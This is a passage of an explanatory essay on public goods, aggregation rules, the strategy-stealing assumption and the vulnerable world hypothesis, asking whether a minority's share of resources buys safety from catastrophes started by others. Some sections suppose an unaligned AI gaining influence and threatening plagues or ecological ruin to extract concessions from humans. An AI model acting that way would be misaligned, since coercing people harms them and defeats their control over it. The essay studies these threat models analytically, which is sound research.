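# Whether a share of the world's resources buys protection from catastrophes caused by others

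## What it means for protection to be non-excludable

People pay for protection from catastrophe, as they do for food or housing, but its benefits often reach people who paid nothing. Economists call such things public goods, and their standard examples include national defence and disease control. Twice the money buys roughly twice as much of many things, such as land. Whether it also buys twice as much protection from dangers caused by others depends on what kind of good that protection is.

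Suppose a few allied states, or some large firms and their backers, hold 10% of the world's wealth, computing power and other resources. As a minority, this group cannot impose rules on the rest. Somewhere in the other 90%, a laboratory with worn-out air filters is working on a respiratory virus, and an accident there would start a pandemic. The group's share could buy it about a tenth of the world's farmland or of next year's computer chips, but containment of the virus cannot be divided into shares. If the virus stays in the laboratory, everyone is spared, including people who have never heard of it. If the virus escapes, the group faces the same pandemic as everyone else, except for whatever defences it has built at home.

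The question came up in a debate about AI and the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized human group has an analogous one that gains about as much. The concepts needed to answer the question are older and come mostly from public finance.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is non-rival if one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. It is non-excludable if nobody can withhold its benefits from people who did not pay for it. A streetlight is both, unlike a loaf of bread. It lights the pavement for the neighbour as well as for the householder who had it put up, and the householder cannot switch it off for the neighbour alone.

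Paul Samuelson gave the first of these ideas its modern form in 1954, when he defined a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions" from anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes this passage, then turns to Richard Musgrave, who proposed excludability as an alternative criterion in 1959. Textbooks now require both properties and usually credit Samuelson with the pair. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* shows that the credit is misplaced, because Musgrave first joined the two criteria in 1969 and the familiar two-by-two table comes from a 1973 book by Musgrave and Musgrave. This history shows that the two properties are independent, so combining them gives four kinds of good.

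| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private goods: food, clothes, a respirator | Club goods: a film in a half-empty cinema, a patented vaccine formula |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool goods: ocean fish, beds in a hospital that turns nobody away | Public goods: national defence, a pandemic that never starts |

Whether a good is excludable depends on the technology and institutions of the time as much as on the good itself, so a good can change category. Radio broadcasts were non-excludable until digital encryption let stations shut out listeners who had not paid. A car is a private good partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any determined person can climb a fence, so a fence keeps land private mainly because a legal system backs it.

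Public goods also provide the same amount to everyone they cover. Once a country has an army, every resident gets the level of defence it provides, whatever level they would have chosen, and cannot opt out or get more. Similarly, when a pandemic is prevented, a group with 10% of the world's resources and a group with a thousandth of 1% both enjoy all of that protection. It can't be split into fractions belonging to different groups, which is the clearest sense in which such protection does not divide in proportion to resources.

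### Prevention, shielding and recovery

"Protection" covers three things that belong in different boxes of the table. Prevention at the source means stopping anyone, anywhere, from starting a catastrophe. Shielding means protecting a particular group from a catastrophe that has already begun elsewhere. Recovery means restoring what the catastrophe destroyed, using stores, spare equipment and surviving skills.

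In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg make a similar distinction, based on when a defence acts. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. They consider humanity as a whole, so they do not need to ask who benefits from each layer. But response and resilience can each benefit everyone or only some people. A team that contains an outbreak in the city where it began protects every other city, much as prevention at the source would, whereas a country that closes its ports against the same outbreak shields only itself. For resilience, they mention people who live cut off from outside contact for months at a time or keep several years' worth of food. The food feeds only those who have it, but if such people's survival keeps the human species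 from dying out, that benefit is not theirs alone.

The International AI Safety Report (2026) sorts resilience measures into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting to the next one. Resistance includes anything done beforehand to lower a shock's likelihood or severity. Grouping the two makes sense for a government planning for a whole population, but it hides the distinction that matters to a minority. Lowering the likelihood of a shock usually benefits the whole world, whereas a measure that lowers its severity, such as a wall, may benefit only the people behind it.

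The best-developed evidence that prevention and shielding differ in who benefits comes from the economics of terrorism. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) treats one country's action against a terrorist group that threatens several countries, such as raiding its camps, arresting its members, or cutting off its money, as a pure public good. It is non-excludable and non-rival because a weaker group threatens all of its targets less. Guarding a country's own airports and embassies protected those targets but shifted some of the danger elsewhere. After airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors from January 1973, hijackings fell steeply, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose over the next three years. When the United States fortified its embassies, terrorists attacked people on embassy grounds less often and diplomats outside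 them more often.

This pattern shows up in what governments fund. Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, argue that states tend to undersupply action against the source of a threat, whose benefits are purely public, and often oversupply defensive measures, which bring a large benefit to the state that takes them. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global Terrorism*, qualify the claim about defence, arguing that a country overspends on it when only its interests at home are at stake but underspends when its people and property are also at risk abroad. In both cases, they conclude that countries undersupply action against the source. Such action can also provoke reprisals against the countries involved. After the American raid on Libya in April 1986, which used British airbases, attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for about three months, then returned to their earlier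 average within roughly a year. Those two countries suffered the reprisals, although any weakening of the threat would have benefited everyone.

Terrorists choose their targets, so attacks move to softer ones. A virus that escapes by accident does not spread this way, and a country that closes its ports does not divert the virus to its neighbour. Shielding against accidents is therefore excludable without harming outsiders, and sometimes it helps them a little.

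Four examples put the definitions to work.

Securing a laboratory is prevention at the source. If the 10% group pays for new filters in the neglected building, the risk from that building falls for the whole world, and the group cannot reserve the benefit for its own members. The protection is also non-rival, since adding a billion people would not reduce how much each person gets.

A vaccine involves three goods. Each dose is a private good, because only one person can use it and a clinic can refuse to give it. The formula is non-rival, but patents make it excludable for a time. The lower chance of infection among people who live around the vaccinated is a public good, which also protects those who refused the vaccine.

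A bunker with a door is excludable. It is a club good until it fills up, and after that the places in it are private goods. In ordinary times, courts and police enforce the owner's right to keep others out, but a catastrophe bad enough to send people into bunkers may leave neither functioning. Unless the owner has also paid for guards, it may therefore be hardest to keep others out when the bunker is most valuable.

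A software patch, which closes a security hole, is non-rival because it costs almost nothing to copy. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a unit of a free economics textbook, classifies even open-source software as excludable because its makers could charge for it. Installing the patch protects one machine. It also leaves attackers one fewer machine to use against others, and nobody can sell that benefit.

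Prevention at the source is almost a pure public good. Shielding and recovery mostly are not, although both provide some benefit to outsiders.

### What others get and what the payer gets

Protection is non-excludable when the group that pays for it cannot keep others from benefiting. This does not determine how much the group itself gains, so the group may still be able to buy safety for itself by spending.

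Suppose the 10% group pays for the neglected laboratory's filters and they work. Outsiders benefit without having paid, which is all that non-excludability means. The group's members also benefit in full, because the risk from that building has fallen as much for them as for everyone else. Similarly, the neighbour's free use of the streetlight doesn't reduce the light for the householder who paid for it. If the reduction in risk is worth more to the group than the filters cost, buying them is in the group's own interest, no matter how many outsiders also benefit. Whether a rich minority will in fact pay for everyone is a further question, about incentives.

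A protective measure can also be excludable without being effective. A bunker's owner can keep everyone else out, but the bunker gives no protection against a pathogen that enters through its air supply.

Part of the trouble is that "excludable" can describe harms as well as goods. CORE Econ applies the term to "public bads", harms such as air pollution that fall on many people at once. By CORE Econ's usage, a bad is excludable if people can be protected from its effects, so the polio vaccine turned polio from a non-excludable bad into an excludable one, even though stopping polio at its source is a non-excludable good. A person who hears only that "protection from epidemics is non-excludable" could easily conclude that nobody can protect themselves from an epidemic, when millions of people have done so by getting vaccinated.

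Two other conditions must hold for a group's spending to buy it no safety. The danger must have many possible sources, including some beyond the group's reach, so that spending on one source leaves the others unchanged. Shielding must also be unavailable, too expensive or too weak. Whether shielding is possible depends on the threat. Economists have worked out the arithmetic of many sources.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

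An aggregation rule is the rule by which separate contributions combine into the protection everyone gets. Public-goods theory long assumed that contributions add up, but in 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that other rules are possible. He illustrated one with Anarchia, an invented low-lying island with no government, where each citizen decides how high a dike to build on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in wherever the dike is lowest, so the lowest dike determines how well the whole island is protected. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's walls to illustrate the three standard rules. If a wall holds by its total strength, the builders' efforts add up. If its height varies and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, only the smallest effort counts. If the city has several walls one behind another, only the highest wall counts.

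X is the protection everyone gets, and x₁, x₂, … , xₙ are the contributions of n builders. Suppose ten landowners each hold a tenth of the coast and each has built to a height of 2 metres. One of them then raises their section to 6 metres.

| Rule | Formula | X before | X after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 20 | 24 |
| Minimum ("weakest link") | X = min(x₁, x₂, … , xₙ) | 2 | 2 |
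| Maximum ("best shot") | X = max(x₁, x₂, … , xₙ) | 2 | 6 |

In every row, the anxious owner spends the same amount and the resulting protection is non-excludable, so all ten owners get the same X. The four extra metres raise protection by a fifth under the sum, triple it under the maximum, and leave it unchanged under the minimum. The spending is useless in the middle row because of the aggregation rule, not because of non-excludability, which is the same in every row.

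How contributions combine into protection depends on the kind of effort. The search for a vaccine is close to a best shot, since one success can serve the world. Contributions to a common fund add up. Keeping dangerous pathogens inside laboratories is much nearer to the weakest link, because one bad laboratory is enough to let a pathogen out. A rich group that runs a tenth of the world's laboratories well cannot make up for one that somebody else runs badly. The pure weakest-link rule is still an idealization, as ten careless laboratories are more dangerous than one. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, allows for such cases by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Weights of one on every contribution give the sum, while a weight of one on the smallest and zero on all the others gives the weakest link. Real prevention probably falls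 between these two, with most of the weight on the smallest contributions. Cornes and Hartley, in *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007), study such intermediate cases under the names "weaker link" and "better shot".

The rule also determines who pays. Free riding means enjoying a good while leaving its cost to others, and Musgrave had described the logic of it in a footnote as early as 1939, as Desmarais-Tremblay recounts: where very many people share the cost of a service, any one of them can cut their payment without noticeably reducing the supply. Varian works out what happens under each rule. Let agent i place a value vᵢ on the system holding, and pay cᵢ for each unit of effort. The chance P that the system holds rises with X, though by less and less. The agent's expected payoff is then

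P(X) · vᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ

Every agent has a level of protection beyond which another unit of effort costs more than it is worth to them, and that level is higher for agents with a higher ratio of value to cost. Under the sum rule, the agent with the highest ratio provides protection up to their preferred level. Everyone else then has more protection than they would have provided themselves, so they contribute nothing. Varian gets the same result for the best shot. Under the weakest link, the agent with the lowest ratio sets the level, because effort above the lowest contribution is wasted and the others know this.

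The number of agents also matters. If their costs differ, adding more of them makes the system more reliable under the sum rule, because the lowest-cost agent decides the outcome and a larger group is more likely to include one with very low costs. Under the weakest-link rule, the highest-cost agent decides the outcome, so adding agents makes the system less reliable. The spread of a technology from five laboratories to five hundred makes prevention harder for this second reason, even if the average laboratory is as careful as before.

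Free riding should be rarest when protection depends on the weakest link, and a small game that Hirshleifer used in a textbook shows why. Each of two players gives up 1 by contributing, and each receives 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. If the other player contributes, a player ends up with 1 by contributing and 0 by holding back, so free riding brings no gain. Both players holding back is also stable, because a lone contributor loses 1. The players therefore need confidence in each other more than they need to be less selfish.

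Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions on human subjects. People free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts, and Harrison and Hirshleifer suspected that this was partly because not every public good follows the sum rule. Theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot. When the subjects moved in sequence, their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When they had to choose simultaneously by sealed bid, which is harder because nobody can respond to anyone else, they still got part of the way to the theoretical ideal. The results support the ordering of the rules well, but they don't measure how states or companies behave with far more at stake. They are also less reassuring about weakest-link threats than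 they may seem, because little free riding means only that people match one another, possibly at a low level. On Varian's account, the person who cares least, or who finds taking care most expensive, sets that level.

All of this assumes that the anxious owner on Anarchia can build only along the shore. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that the story doesn't require this restriction. An owner who distrusts the neighbours can build a dike around all of their own land, including the inland side, and stay dry when the rest of the island floods. Brooks takes a square island with two owners, each holding half. A coastal dike needs two side-lengths of wall per owner and protects only up to the height of the neighbour's. A complete ring needs three side-lengths and protects to whatever height the owner builds it. Brooks finds the same escape in other stock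 examples of the weakest link. Atlantic convoys in the Second World War left stragglers behind instead of always keeping to the speed of their slowest ship, and the liner *Queen Mary* made most of the crossing without an escort, relying on its speed for safety.

The ring is a form of shielding, and it works only because a wall can stop water. It frees the owner's fate from the weakest contribution, but it is expensive. If two owners wall themselves off one after the other, and the second uses the first one's inland wall, they build five side-lengths in total, where a joint dike around the island would take four. Smaller holdings need more wall relative to their area. An owner with a tenth of the island, in a strip across one end, needs 2.2 side-lengths, or 55% of the wall that would protect the entire island. Even a square plot of the same area needs about 32%.

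## Why a share of resources does not become a share of safety

Some AI researchers expect a group's share of resources today to give it roughly the same share of influence over the long-run future. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagined a world where humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) controls the other 1%. Christiano wrote that we might hope for at least 99% of the universe's resources to then go to things humans like, on average across the possible outcomes.

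The hope rests on the idea that humans can do whatever the AI does. If the AI makes money by building chip factories, people with the same resources and their own AI systems can build chip factories too, and keep the profits. They need to gather flexible influence, meaning power over the future that they can decide later how to use, because they don't yet know what they will want in the very long run, whereas the AI may have known from the start.

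The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of board games. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy. Christiano explained in the comments that the humans' AI would find its plan using the same procedure as the rival AI. It wouldn't have to watch the rival and imitate it, which would often be too late.

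### Taylor's result for unit-sum games

Christiano took the argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, every player receives a share of zero or more, and the shares always add up to one. The game is symmetric if any two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above one, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players in any symmetric unit-sum game can secure an expected combined share of at least (k − 1)/k.

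In a game with 100 players, 99 form a coalition against the last. The lone player picks an action at random, and each coalition member independently picks one using the same probabilities. Because the rules are the same for every player, all 100 expect the same share. The shares add up to one, so each player expects one hundredth and the coalition expects 99 hundredths. If the opponent is made up of several players, the coalition splits into teams of the opponent's size, and each team copies the opponent as a unit.

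Taylor pointed out that this is difficult to apply because the coalition has to know its opponent's strategy well enough to copy it, and in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. A mining company in Chile can't repeat what a bank in London does. "The same action" would have to mean something like a general method for turning one's circumstances into a plan, and Taylor saw no obvious way to infer such a method from another agent's behaviour.

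The theorem also does not guarantee that a minority with 10% of the world's resources will have 10% of the influence, even in a world without catastrophes. Taylor described a symmetric game in which each player names a whole number from 1 to k, and everyone who named the most popular number splits the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number always wins. An outsider has one chance in k of naming the same number, so if k is 1,000, all the outsiders together can expect at most a thousandth of the prize.

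Small majorities can do badly too. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and everyone who chose the more common colour pays 1 into a pot that the others share equally. Two allies who choose different colours always come out ahead of the other three. The three do best when two of them choose one colour and the third chooses the other, but they still lose half a unit in total. If the payoffs are rescaled so that they are never negative and add up to one, these three-fifths of the players get exactly half of the total, the minimum that Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

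### Christiano's own doubts

Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, with failure to align AI at the top, and concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. Readers of the forum were more doubtful. The 23 who answered a poll on the site gave a median probability of 28% that the approximation is good enough. Respondents were self-selected, so the figure is weak evidence of expert opinion, but it does show that the assumption was never a consensus, even among people who found it useful.

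Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for an AI alignment newsletter, accepted that humans would probably keep 99% of resources if they already held that share, had solved alignment and did not fight among themselves. Shah was less sure how the world would reach that point, since unaligned systems would probably end up with most resources if alignment were not solved.

Christiano added that a large coalition has a better option than copying, since a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. Most of what governments do about dangerous materials works this way. But the majority has to know that the dangerous minority exists and agree on what to do about it. A group with only a tenth of the world's resources does not have this option.

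### When the total can shrink

In a unit-sum game, no move can destroy part of the prize. Suppose instead that the lone player's best strategy has a 1% chance of destroying everything. If the other 99 players copy it, the world faces 100 separate 1% risks, and its chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The symmetry still holds because all players have the same expected share, but that share is now about 0.37% of the original prize. The coalition expects 36%, down from 99%.

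Copying thus preserves the coalition's share of whatever resources remain, but makes it less likely that any will. Christiano allows for this in his post when he writes that human decisions mostly affect the long-term future by changing how much weight different preferences get "(or by causing extinction)". A group's share of resources mainly affects how much weight its preferences get, but its safety depends on whether human decisions cause extinction.

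### Many sources of catastrophe

A catastrophe can start in many places, more or less independently, and each group controls only the places it owns. If the harm reaches everyone wherever it began, a group's safety depends mostly on places it doesn't control.

Suppose the world is divided into 100 groups of equal size, each with a 1% chance per decade of causing a global catastrophe. A rich minority controls ten of these groups and reduces each one's chance of causing a catastrophe to zero.

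| Groups made perfectly safe | Chance that nobody causes a catastrophe in a decade |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% |
| 10 | 40.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% |
| 90 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 100% |

The minority has done everything possible at home and still faces a 60% chance of catastrophe. The chance of survival doesn't reach 90% until about 90 of the 100 groups are safe.

In general, if the world's chance of survival is S₀ to begin with, and a group removes a fraction s of the sources, the chance becomes

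S = S₀^(1 − s)

With S₀ = 0.366 and s = 0.1, this gives 0.405. The exponent is 0.9 because the group's share removes a tenth of the sources of danger for everyone. If the total risk is small, this reduces it by close to a tenth. With a risk of 0.01% per group, for example, the world's risk would fall from about 1% to about 0.9%. At the higher risk in the table, the chance of catastrophe falls from 63.4% to 59.5%, a reduction of only about 6%, because in many of the cases where the minority prevented a catastrophe, another group would have caused one anyway.

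Making a group safe also raises the chance of survival more when more of the other groups are already safe. Making the first ten groups safe adds about four percentage points, while making the last ten safe adds almost ten points. This puts the case between Hirshleifer's sum and weakest-link rules.

If the minority grows from ten groups to twenty and makes them all safe, it doubles its share of influence over whatever future there is, but its chance of surviving to see that future rises only from about 40% to 45%.

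The chance of survival falls over time. If nothing changes for five decades, the world has a 0.7% chance of surviving with no safe groups, 1.1% with ten, and about 60% with 90. These figures assume a risk of 1% per group per decade, which nobody has measured, and the real risk may be far lower. The relation between the group's share and its safety doesn't depend on that figure, but it does depend on the sources of risk being independent, equally dangerous and able to harm everyone.

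### Are the sources independent?

Real laboratories and companies use the same equipment, read the same papers and make the same mistakes. If the 1% risk came entirely from one hidden flaw shared by all 100 groups, either all of them would fail or none would, and the world would have a 99% chance of surviving the decade. Such correlation makes the total risk much smaller than the table shows.

It doesn't help the careful minority, though. If the ten groups fix the flaw only for themselves and tell nobody, the other 90 still fail together whenever the flaw matters, and survival stays at 99%. Their spending buys them no protection, whereas it raised survival by four percentage points when the sources were independent. But any number of groups can use the same fix, so if it were published and everyone adopted it, one group's work would remove the entire risk.

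Groups also respond to one another. If the minority slows down to be careful, its rivals may take more risks to overtake it, or they may feel less pressure and slow down too. The table holds each group's risk fixed, so it leaves out both reactions.

Another link between sources arises when many groups face the same decision, such as whether to publish the recipe for a dangerous virus. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. If any one group can act for everyone, the group that most overestimates the benefits will act, even if most groups judge correctly. Armstrong (2012) followed up their paper with *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. The danger again grows with the number of groups, even if none of them is malicious or especially careless. Groups that know about the curse can agree to wait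 for one another's judgement before acting, but such an agreement can't prevent accidents such as a leaking air filter.

### Are they equally dangerous?

The assumption of equal risk is the least realistic of the three. The minority's gain from making itself safe depends on its share of the danger, which may be very different from its share of resources. In the formula, s should therefore stand for the fraction of the total danger that the group removes.

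A rich minority may own most of the advanced laboratories or the most capable AI systems. If its ten groups account for half of the danger, making them safe raises the chance of survival from 37% to 61%. The minority's first duty is then to make its own groups safe, which also protects it fairly well. If its groups have always been careful and account for only a hundredth of the danger, making them perfectly safe raises the chance of survival by less than half a percentage point.

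Most of the danger may also come from one group outside the minority. Suppose one reckless group has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and each of the other 99 has a 0.1% chance. The world then has about a 63% chance of surviving. If ten careful groups make themselves perfectly safe, that chance rises to 64%, whereas stopping the reckless group raises it to 91%. Christiano's remark about majorities applies most strongly here, since stopping one known offender is much easier than supervising 90 ordinary groups. A minority, however, would have to persuade or pay the offender.

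### Does the harm reach everyone?

A group that can shield itself, like the owner on Anarchia who builds a dike around all their land, no longer depends entirely on what others do. Suppose the minority has made its own ten groups safe and has a shield that stops half of the catastrophes that start elsewhere. Each outside group then poses a 0.5% risk to it, and its chance of escaping harm for a decade rises from 40% to about 64%. If the shield stops nine in ten, the chance is 91%, slightly better than if the minority had no shield but had persuaded 80 other groups to become perfectly safe.

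So the conclusion depends much more on this premise than on the exact number of sources. A moderately good shield protects its owner more than perfect conduct at home does. If money can buy such a shield, resources can buy safety, though not necessarily in proportion.

Protection may require a way of life that people reject. People could survive engineered diseases and AI-driven persuasion by living in sealed bunkers and limiting their contact with outside ideas. An AI system would give up little by living this way, because it doesn't need air or conversation. Christiano's similar argument about ordinary spending is that if an AI with 1% of resources devotes all of them to the long-run future and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. People who also spend resources on enjoying the present have less left for defence.

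### Strategies that cautious groups cannot copy

A group may cause a catastrophe by accident, but it may also threaten one to get what it wants. Strategy-stealing fails differently against threats, because the other side may be unable to use the same weapons even if it has access to them.

Christiano described a world where 99% of agents hold values X and 1% hold values Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The X-agents can't answer with the same threat, because they would be threatening to destroy a world that is almost entirely theirs. Christiano was unsure how serious this problem was, but thought it could be a big deal. The threat has to be credible, and Y-agents who would rather have 1% of the world than none may struggle to convince anyone that they would carry it out.

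An agent that doesn't mind whether the world survives can gain without threatening anyone, by taking profitable risks that others refuse, such as skipping the tests on a dangerous technology to reach the market first. Christiano thought this mattered less because extinction is much easier to cause on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone, Christiano argued, but not so few that accidents become the larger danger. This may be right, but the risk of deliberate extinction remains. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post that some people do want everyone dead, for instance to end all suffering, and could build AI systems with that aim. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. They belong to what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

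Human bodies create a further asymmetry. An AI that cares only about making paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people live on. People can't make the same threats in return, because the AI can't get sick and doesn't need those ecosystems. They could threaten the power stations and chip factories that it needs, and Christiano acknowledged that machines' dependence on complicated infrastructure might turn out to be the greater weakness. Keeping humans alive may also take few resources. Even so, an AI that serves people has to protect them as well as itself, because they decide what it should do.

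Free riding is a milder, nonviolent version of the problem. In another comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden noted that small groups have more reason to free ride on public goods such as a lower risk of extinction. Suppose a majority holds 90 of 100 units of resources and spends 18 of them on prevention, while a minority holds the other 10 and spends nothing. The majority is left with 72 units, so the minority's share grows from 10% to about 12%, though both groups are equally safe. If the majority also spends nothing, it keeps its 90% share but loses the protection.

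### The button game

Dai later reduced the problem to a game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win. A would most like to win but would be fairly content if B won, while B cares only about winning.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button that ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also pass, or surrender and let B win. If A passes, B gets the same three options, but pressing the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

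The solution starts with B's decision. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this. For A, passing therefore means a 60% chance that B wins, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button.

Both players had the same button with the same odds, so A could have copied B's strategy. A's only handicap was having more to lose. It declined to press because a 40% chance of ruin is worse for a player who would have been content to surrender. If A valued B's victory as little as B values A's, surrendering would be worth nothing to A, and A would press and win 60% of the time.

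A does badly even if B moves first. If B passed, A would pass too, because an even chance of either player winning is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 to A, more than pressing or surrendering. Passing is therefore worth only 1.5 to B, while pressing is worth 1.8, so B presses at once. A's expected payoff falls to 1.2, and this time the world actually runs a 40% risk of ruin.

The result depends on the numbers. If A valued B's victory at 1.5 instead of 2, A would do better by pressing than by surrendering, and would fight. The game proves that equal access to a dangerous strategy can bring unequal results, but it doesn't show how often real conflicts have this form. In practice, players can also bargain. Dai answered that bargaining doesn't remove the disadvantage. The original game already ends in an outcome that can't be made better for one player without making it worse for the other, and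 the more cautious player still gives way.

### Is the long-run contest close to unit-sum?

In the button game, the two payoffs add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose. Dai drew the general lesson that strategy-stealing needs a fixed total, which neither the world at large nor a technological race has. He therefore found it puzzling that people working on AI safety relied on strategy-stealing so much.

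One reply was that most people use the assumption as a starting point, not as a theorem. They then look for the reasons it fails in a given situation and try to estimate how much each one matters. Christiano had similarly described it as something to suppose for the sake of argument. This is a reasonable defence of the assumption as a starting point, but it doesn't justify moving straight from "we hold 10% of the resources" to "we have 10% of the safety", because catastrophe is one of the failures that people using the assumption should look for. By one count, only two of Christiano's eleven failures come from a total that is not fixed, so Dai's game covers only part of the list.

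A more substantial reply was that the contest becomes close to unit-sum once people have almost completely solved alignment. Those who care mainly about the very long run care mostly about the resources of distant galaxies, and the quantity of those is nearly fixed, so one side's gain is another's loss, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state, and the collapse spreads at almost the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

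Dai doubted that the quantity would stay fixed. Wars could destroy part of it, and the mere possibility of war gives an advantage to whoever minds destruction least. The economist Robin Hanson had also argued that a race to colonize space could consume much of what the colonists were racing for. Dai illustrated this with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning some of what they own. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

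(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

Each player does best, given what the other does, by burning 0.25. They then split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without a race, they would each have finished with 1.

The disagreement was about physics. In Dai's formula, burning more resources always wins a larger share. The opposing view was that a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources is enough to send probes at nearly the highest useful speed, so burning more would gain almost nothing. Dai conceded that an argument based on the energy needed to go faster was inconclusive, then suggested that colonists could burn resources on more ships. Neither side settled the question, and the main defender of the unit-sum view admitted that he or she had not studied it closely.

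The dispute over waste matters less for safety than it may seem, because two players who burn half a galaxy in a race lose equally and would both welcome an agreement to stop. The exceptions are more troubling. If anyone with a small amount of resources could trigger vacuum decay, everyone's survival would depend on preventing it everywhere, just as it depended on all 100 groups in the table. One such exception would be enough to put everyone at risk, even if the rest of the contest were close to unit-sum.

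The reply also assumes that people have already solved alignment and that the main thing left to decide is how to divide the stars. The laboratory with worn-out air filters can cause its accident before then, and a group that doesn't survive until the division gets no share.

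## Vulnerable-world reasoning and the group that guards only itself

Nobody knows how many people and organizations could start a global catastrophe, and the number depends partly on what people invent next. In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can survive or must destroy itself. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* lists the speech as an early version of an idea that Nick Bostrom made precise in 2019.

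In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

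That condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are involved.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

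Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% of the population is about 1.2 billion people. That percentage is more than double the share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

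Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Why one success can be enough

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a bomb. One person still could not devastate civilization, because it would be very hard to build hundreds of bombs and get them into hundreds of cities. But among billions of people, hundreds would probably each destroy a city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, without needing to coordinate.

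Suppose the bomb were only moderately easy to make, so that five semi-skilled people needed a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons. Most cities might then escape destruction. In "moderately easy bio-doom", Bostrom keeps the five people and the year of work but replaces the bomb with a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release. He expects that some group would then probably destroy civilization within a few years.

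A wealthy minority can protect itself better from the bomb than from the biological agent. A bomb destroys the city it is in, so a group that searches vehicles at its borders and watches its own residents can keep some bombs out of its cities, and most of the benefit goes to its members. The same policing does little to protect them from the biological agent, which can reach them from another continent.

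Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing the agent, the chance of at least one release in a year would be 55%. If a tenth of them lived in the minority's territory and perfect policing stopped them all, the chance would fall to 51%. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the minority would remove only a tenth of the sources whatever the true figure.

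### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom calls both of these scenarios Type-1 vulnerabilities and describes three other types.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the devastation happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | Responsible people go ahead with a technology after normal checks, and have misjudged the risk |
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Destruction becomes so easy that a few people with unusual motives can cause it |
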